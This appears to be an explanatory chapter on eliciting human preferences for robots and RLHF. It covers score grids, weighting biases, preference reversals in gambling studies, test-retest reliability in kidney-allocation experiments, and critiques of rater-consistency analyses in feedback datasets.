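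Suppose one feature is the distance a robot keeps from people. Most users want more distance, so the designer allows only weights of zero or above. But Ana's neighbor is blind and wants the robot close enough to hear where it is. His true weight is −0.3. Each time the algorithm halves the range, he truthfully picks the lower half. After five answers, the remaining range is 0 to 0.03, and the robot acts as though he hardly cares how close it comes. His answers are consistent with each other, so they don't reveal the error.

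A designer can watch for weights that end up at the edge of the permitted range. They can also ask whether the user prefers the robot nearer or farther away, by showing two runs that differ only in how close it comes. If the user picks the closer run, the limit is in the wrong place.

Limits on which values people can enter can also prevent a fix. In Ana's original room, a score of −50 for exiting stopped the robot from finishing early for partial points. Neither she nor the software could enter that score in a grid that accepts only positive numbers.

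### One criterion or two

Decision analysts, who help people weigh choices with several criteria, have long known that splitting a criterion into two tends to raise its total weight. People don't lower the weight of each half enough to keep the total the same.

Suppose a form asks Ana to divide 100 points among speed, battery use and careful handling. She has no strong view, so she divides them evenly. She can choose between two plans, and the table shows how well each does, from 0 to 1.

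| Criterion | Fast plan | Gentle plan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Battery use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful handling | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With 33.3 points per criterion, the fast plan wins by 56.7 to 53.3. Suppose the designer replaces "careful handling" with two criteria, "keeps the suitcase upright" and "avoids bumps", and each plan does as well on both as it did on careful handling. If Ana again divides her points evenly, handling receives 50 points instead of 33.3, and the gentle plan wins by 62.5 to 47.5.

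The same thing can happen in a score grid, because the points add up. If the grid lists "the suitcase is upright" and "the suitcase's wheels are on the floor" as separate facts, and Ana gives 50 points to each, she has counted one wish twice.

Splitting an objective can also correct its weight. Ana may think of bumps only when she sees the word, as Bond and colleagues' business students did with many of their objectives. If so, her higher weight for handling could be more accurate. To find out, the designer can show her both parts of handling and then ask her to compare handling as a whole with speed.

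### Weights that ignore the range

Weights also depend on how much each outcome can vary. Suppose a traveler would pay 50 cents to save a minute. The available trips take 20 to 40 minutes and cost 10 to 20 dollars. The difference between the slowest and fastest trips is worth 10 dollars, the same as the difference in fares, so time and money should each get 50% of the weight.

Then some trips costing up to 50 dollars appear. The fares now differ by 40 dollars, while the difference in time is still worth 10, so the weights should be 20% for time and 80% for money. Studies in decision analysis find that people adjust too little when a range changes. If the traveler moves only to 40% and 60%, the implied price of a minute is

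$$\frac{40/20}{60/40}=1.33\text{ dollars}$$

which is more than two and a half times the true price. If the traveler keeps the original weights, it is 2 dollars. A planner using either figure would buy faster trips that the traveler doesn't think are worth the money.

Even careful people may do this, because "How important is money to you?" sounds like a question about their values, which haven't changed. The software, however, treats the answer as the importance of the difference between 10 and 50 dollars. Drichoutis and Nacka (2025), in *User interface effects in preference elicitation*, registered an experiment that will test whether input formats and value ranges also affect how much people bid for cookies.

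*Swing weighting* avoids the problem by putting the range into the question. The traveler imagines the worst possible trip, which takes 40 minutes and costs 50 dollars, and chooses whether to reduce the fare to 10 dollars or the time to 20 minutes. Reducing the fare saves 40 dollars, while the 20 minutes are worth only 10 dollars to the traveler, so they choose the fare, which gets 100 points. They then judge the other improvement to be a quarter as valuable, so it gets 25 points. Dividing each score by the total of 125 gives the correct weights, 80% for money and 20% for time.

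The method can also reveal a splitting effect if one question improves both halves of a criterion together. If Ana gives 50 points each to "upright" and "avoids bumps", but only 60 to having both, the separate scores overstate how much she cares about handling. (A low figure for both could also mean that one makes the other less important, in which case adding the scores is wrong anyway.)

Swing weighting reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, because people still have to judge proportions and the designer has to know the best and worst outcomes in advance. A direct choice is a useful check on the weights. If they imply that 20 minutes are worth 10 dollars, the traveler should be willing to pay 8 dollars to save 20 minutes, but not 12.

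### When constraints help

A goal checklist that limits people's options could prevent many of the mistakes that were most common in Rani and colleagues' main study, where people ticked facts that were true only midway through the task. Ana's form allows so few goals that software can work out, before she opens it, which ones the robot can reach. When she ticks "the suitcase is on the floor by the desk", the form can disable "the robot is holding the suitcase" and explain that both can't be true at the end. The explanation matters because she may have wanted the robot to carry the suitcase rather than drag it. If the box only turned gray, she wouldn't know that the form hadn't recorded this preference.

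Score grids could have a similar safeguard. Before accepting a grid, the software could calculate which behavior would score highest and warn the user if the robot would never exit. This would catch a grid that awards 10 points for moving with the suitcase, which leads the robot to go back and forth forever.

Preventing contradictions in people's answers, as Shi and Knox do, is riskier. It spares people from having to resolve conflicts, but it also hides mistakes such as the traveler's misread fare. If a person makes a choice that a system had treated as impossible, the system's set of options must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it return to some safe behavior. A form that accepts only the expected answers prevents people from revealing this kind of error.

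Designers may also leave an option off a form deliberately to limit what people can specify. Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat people equally by not detecting their gender, age or social class. Most of their participants would presumably welcome a form with no line for gender. A form with no line for "upright" restricts people in the same way, but the people affected would want that line restored.

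A designer can test a constraint by giving some users the form without it. Users who make an entry that the constraint would have blocked are then shown the behavior that results. If nearly all of them withdraw the entry, the constraint prevents mistakes, but if many keep it, the constraint blocks choices that people still want after seeing the results.

To measure the effect of a default, a designer needs to compare people who saw different defaults. Suppose "the suitcase is upright" starts out ticked for half of the users and blank for the other half, and 90% of the first group and 55% of the second submit it ticked. The difference shows that the default affects what people submit, but not which group's entries are closer to what people want. To find out, the designer could ask everyone to choose between a robot that delivers the suitcase upright in 40 seconds and one that delivers it on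 its side in 15. If about 90% of both groups choose the upright delivery, the ticked box helped people ask for something they wanted. If about 55% of both groups do, it led many people to request a slower delivery for no benefit. If the two groups choose differently, the default may have changed their judgment as well as their entries, so the designer would need to offer the same choice to people who had never seen the form.

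## Do people have settled preferences to state?

When a pre-ticked box changes what Ana submits, the form may have distorted a preference she already had, or she may have had no preference until the form asked for one. A better form can recover an existing preference. But if she had none, any form helps produce her answer, and a designer has to test the form as a measuring instrument before relying on what people enter.

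### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence that asking can shape a preference comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets in which one bet was likelier to win and the other had a bigger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe one of the pairs:

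| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 97% | $4 | $1 | $3.85 |
| Long shot | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

In three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 261 male undergraduates choose between paired bets, one safe and one a long shot, and later price each bet separately. Students who had chosen the safe bet often gave the long shot the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for everything else, so the long shot's $16 prize raises its price. People choosing between two bets don't have this starting point.

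Random slips can't easily explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who chose a safe bet (almost certain to win 400 points) over a long shot (an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600) all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said, "Yeah." If he had traded at his own prices, he could have bought the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred, and sold that for 400, losing 150 points each time.

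The effect also occurs among people who aren't students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

Two interfaces can therefore collect contradictory objectives from the same person, even if that person answers each one consistently. Ana might enter 30 seconds as the longest delay she would accept for a gentle landing, then watch two runs and pick the rough one because the gentle one took 20 seconds longer. An algorithm that treats both answers as evidence of one hidden reward function must misinterpret at least one of them.

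Slovic generalized this result in 1995, arguing that people construct preferences when asked for them. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarize it, people use whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. The wording of a question can therefore change the answer even when the facts are the same. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

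These experiments don't show that people never have settled preferences, though, because the bets in each pair were deliberately close in value. People already know, for example, that they would rather win $16 than lose it.

### Collecting feedback as survey research

If answers depend on how someone asks, then collecting them is a kind of survey research, and that field's standards apply. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, make this argument about the human feedback that companies use to train language models. The companies tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behavior, and filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards on several points, including whether the questions measure what they are meant to and which population the raters represent.

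They also compare feedback collection to content moderation, because the feedback determines what a model may produce. After reading OpenAI's public reports and product documentation from 2017 onward, they conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose views a model reflects. Outsiders also can't check whether the raters' answers are right.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes how preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and can become circular when the options are complex. Specialists know about these problems and disagree mainly about how much they matter.

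### Asking the same question for two weeks

The simplest way to find out whether someone has a settled preference is to ask the same question again later. *Test-retest reliability* is how closely the person's answers agree. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured it by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize.

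The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding those who had answered less than half of the questions. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 90% of the time on pairs that divided people.

Those last figures are less impressive than they look, because this measure can't fall below 50%, even for someone who tosses a coin. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability $p$ will contradict themselves with probability $2p(1-p)$ when asked twice. For one of the divisive pairs, $p$ averaged 0.858 with a standard deviation of 0.141 across people, so the average chance of a contradiction was

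$$2\,(0.858-0.858^2-0.141^2)=0.20$$

or one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2%. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). Their choices were least stable when their other answers implied that they saw the two patients as nearly tied.

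Perhaps some of them were indifferent. A person who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each day without their values changing. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the result still matters to the patients. They also note that questions about near-ties reveal the most about where a person draws the line, which is why methods that halve the remaining range end up asking them.

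The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and checked how often two models made the same prediction. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small gap would probably have been wider if the models of different people had also used one session each, instead of the answers from all their sessions.

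An artificial participant that always followed one fixed rule scored 89% on the same test. Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap could also come from ordinary mistakes, since the artificial participant never made any.

### Telling a changed mind from noise

Suppose Ana judges the same pair of runs on ten days. If she picks the gentle run eight times and then the fast one twice, she may have changed her mind. If she picks the fast one only on days three and seven, she more likely slipped or was undecided. Both records give her a stability of 80%, but a robot should follow a considered change of mind and ignore a slip.

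Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate the two in a larger study of kidney choices. They analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

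The researchers sorted participants by whether their answers to repeated pairs were stable, and by whether models fitted to successive sessions agreed.

| Group | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | They relied on fewer of the patients' details |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | They also relied on fewer details, but started with more |
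| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Little; they kept using many details |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | The importance of each detail kept shifting |

These numbers don't measure how common unstable preferences are, because the researchers divided people at the median of each measure, which puts about half of any sample in the "unstable" category. The groups also don't show why people changed. Those who relied on fewer details over time may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have grown tired, in which case their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't identify the reason from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

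Their best evidence of real change comes from people whose answers and models were unstable. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session got worse at predicting these people's choices as they answered more questions. Constant noise would have made the model equally inaccurate throughout, but growing boredom could also produce this decline.

The study's design allows a cleaner test because each repeated pair appeared twice in every session, so researchers can compare how often people contradict themselves within a session and between sessions. If Ana contradicts herself 10% of the time within a session and 10% of the time between sessions two weeks apart, noise explains all of her contradictions. If the between-session rate is 25%, something changed between the sessions. The published stability scores pool within-session and between-session repeats.

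Interviews suggest that people sometimes form their views while explaining them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to talk through similar kidney choices. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A single survey would have recorded only each person's first answer.

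### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer and argue that people who collect feedback should work out which kind each answer is before combining it with others.

| Kind of answer | What is behind it | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the form requires it | Scores for the same item change at random over time | Exclude it or give it less weight |
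| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the moment | Scores change when the wording does | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty form | High scores for obvious failures, or effects of order | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be forming | Similar answers across times and wordings | Use it |

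Someone with no opinion will also give different answers when the wording changes, so Ghafouri and colleagues look at the content too and ask whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

They first applied this scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person scored the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that was still forming.

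The researchers selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% figure can't be used to estimate how often people answer without a preference. The classification also depended on the researchers' own judgment of the content. They counted all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but that mostly restates the rule that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. The person who scored "Hello" may have been reacting to something else, since Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM's scores as holistic judgments of whole conversations.

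The paper's broader figures for PRISM are harder to interpret. The main text reports that 20% of 683 pairs of similar prompts received scores at least 15 points apart, while an appendix gives 55% of 43,933 pairs for what appears to be the same setting. When the researchers also required the AI's responses to be identical, only 65 of 135 inconsistent cases remained. In the other 70, people had given different scores to different responses, which is not inconsistent.

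Ghafouri and colleagues also chose the 15-point cutoff, which they justify as roughly one standard deviation of the score differences. If such differences follow a bell curve, a cutoff set this way will label about a third of them inconsistent, however small they are. When they used each person's own standard deviation as the cutoff, 46% of PRISM pairs and 31% of pairs in a second dataset counted as inconsistent. Doubling the cutoff lowered these shares to 21% and 15%.

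### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words.

| Subject of the request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
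|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, people scored the two requests within 15 points of each other 71% of the time. But one person gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. In the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be clearly worse, but people rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the other about 8% of the time.

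Three pairs are too few to show how often wording matters, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One Goldman Sachs request is about the degrees executives commonly hold, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. Only one of the reactor requests mentions "ignoring alarms", so a careful reader might reasonably find that one more worrying. Even so, a difference of 100 points is hard to defend as a considered judgment.

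Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters tend to judge requests as less harmful. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

This claim is weaker than the others because of how the paper measured inconsistency. It counted people as inconsistent if their scores varied about as much within a topic, such as privacy, as across all topics, and it didn't use repeated questions. But requests within a topic differ, so someone who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 looks less consistent, and has a lower average, than someone who gives both 90. The raters who seemed permissive and unstable may have been the ones who distinguished between mild and serious requests.

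The 18.6% is also uncertain. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters counted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half counted. If the 18.6% is the sum of both, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

### Whether the errors cancel out

People who collect feedback can reply that occasional contradictions do no harm if they are random. If individual scores scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 scores will typically be off by only 2. The app requests in PluriHarms fit this reply well, because more than a fifth of people gave them very different scores, yet the two averages are one point apart.

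The reactor requests don't fit it, because their averages are 15 points apart. Averaging can't remove an effect that pushes most people in the same direction. If the wording adds a fixed bias $b$, the typical error of an average of $n$ scores is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. With $\sigma=20$ and a bias of 7.5 points, half the gap between the reactor requests, the error is 21.4 points for one person, 7.8 for 100 people and 7.5 for 10,000. More raters make the average more precise without making it right.

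Statisticians can try to model the bias. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat learning from human feedback as the statistical problem of estimating hidden preferences, and the uncertainty about them, from answers that are noisy, subjective and different from person to person. A model of this kind could give each person their own reliability $\beta$ and each wording its own offset.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but object that the models treat four different problems as one kind of noise. This objection seems too strong, since setting $\beta$ to zero already represents an answer that contains no information. A more basic problem with richer models is that they cannot be used to determine, from Ana's single answer to one wording of a question, whether she has a firm preference, tossed a coin or reacted to a particular word. Estimating these effects requires repeated and reworded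 questions, which are the same tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

Many judgments also need no such correction. Participants in the kidney studies almost never contradicted themselves about the clearest cases. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' concession that choices between clearly better and clearly worse results are often stable.

Another defense of current methods is that mistakes about near-ties do little harm. If Ana is almost indifferent between waiting 10 seconds and 15, she loses little when the robot gets her preference wrong. This argument is good when the robot serves only her and makes the same small trade-off every day. It is much weaker when other people bear the consequences, as in kidney allocation, or when a system applies a weight it learned from small trade-offs to large ones.

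### Consistent answers about the wrong thing

Even perfect test-retest reliability doesn't make an answer valid. *Reliability* means an instrument gives the same reading each time, and *validity* means it measures what its designer intended. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

Suppose a robot's interface shows Ana pairs of delivery runs with the question "Which delivery is more careful?" The designer means the one that keeps the suitcase upright, but Ana thinks "careful" means slow. She picks the slower run in all ten pairs, and does so again two weeks later when the question is reworded, so she passes every consistency test. If the slower runs also happened to keep the suitcase upright, her answers match the designer's expectations too. The robot may still learn to carry her suitcase slowly and then drop it at the desk.

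Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They acknowledge that their consistency tests can't detect this. To find Ana's misunderstanding, the designer could ask her to explain a few choices, or show her a slow run that ends in a drop next to a quick one that ends upright. If she still calls the slow one more careful, the designer will know that the question is wrong.

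Whether an answer is valid also depends on its purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge AI outputs. They may extend the designers' views to new cases, in which case the designers can check these judgments against their own. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, so expertise matters and agreement between them is reassuring. Or they may have the authority to decide as representatives of the public, in which case there are no correct answers to check theirs against, and disagreement between them is not an error.

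Ana has that kind of authority over her own suitcase, because no expert can tell her how long she should be willing to wait. A designer can still check that she understood the question and stands by her answer after seeing how the robot acts on it.

### Helping people form a preference

If people form preferences when someone asks, an interface can try to help them do it well. Decision analysts have worked this way for decades. Two of their methods, described earlier, are asking why each aim matters and asking people to weigh improvements over a stated range. These methods are meant to get people to consider everything relevant before they commit to a number.

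For the gentle landing, Ana might first see the range of landings the robot can do, from a soft one in 40 seconds to a rough one in 15. She enters the longest extra delay she would accept, then chooses between several pairs of runs. If she entered 30 seconds but turned down a delay of 20, the software shows her both answers side by side and asks which she wants to keep and why. A few days later, it shows her the result again.

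Practice alone may not be enough to settle people's preferences. There is some reason to expect it to help, since Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research on how preferences can become more stable with experience, and methods for assistants whose users are still learning what they want. But their own participants answered up to 300 kidney questions, and those with the least stable answers and models showed little sign of settling down.

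The helper may end up supplying the preference. Boerstler and colleagues mention a study in which people's kidney judgments varied with the feedback they received and where it came from. Software that asks Ana to resolve a contradiction also pressures her to be consistent, and she may resolve it in whichever way is quickest. If she gives the same answer a week later, she may only be remembering what she agreed to. Training people to judge by a particular measure raised a similar doubt, because answers that fit better aren't necessarily truer.

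A designer can measure some of this influence. Half of the users could hear first about the risk to the laptop, and the other half about the wasted time, before both groups go through the same steps. If the first group accepts an average delay of 25 seconds and the second group 12, the order of the conversation has produced much of the answer, which would not be the case if the averages were 18 and 19. The two versions can still share a bias, so the comparison works best when people who disagree about the question design them.

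### Tests to build in

For projects that pay raters, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so at those rates each person must judge roughly 200 to 400 items. This many repeats can identify someone who answers at random, but is too few to rank the others by consistency. With 20 repeats, the estimated consistency of a person who is consistent 85% of the time will typically be off by 8 percentage points.

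More expensive versions either reword 10% to 15% of the items, or repeat 20% to 30% after one or two weeks and interview 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria.

Ana may answer only 20 questions, so repeating 5% of them would mean repeating just one. An interface for one person should therefore calculate which of her answers would change the robot's behavior if she reversed them, and ask those questions again on another day. It should change the format as well as the wording, so that a number is checked against a choice, because the student with the two bets would have passed any test that used only one format. If her answers conflict, it is better to show her what the robot would do under each one, and let her say that she doesn't mind, than to average them into a compromise she never expressed.

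Two experiments would do much to settle the dispute. In the first, people would specify an objective of their own in two sessions two weeks apart, both by entering numbers and by making choices. They would answer some questions more than once in each session. If they have settled preferences and only make mistakes in reporting them, they should contradict themselves no more often between sessions than within them, and the two formats should lead to the same specification as they answer more questions. If people instead form their preferences while answering, each format could give a stable result that differs from the other's, as happened with the student.

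The second experiment would test whether filtering people's answers, or helping people give them, produces a robot they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting answers by consistency improves what a system learns. Researchers could build one robot from a person's raw answers, another from only the answers that passed the tests, and a third from answers given with structured help. The person would use each for a week without knowing which was which, then choose one to keep, and choose again a month later. If people keep the robot built from raw answers as often as the others, the extra questions aren't worth their time, even if they often contradict themselves.
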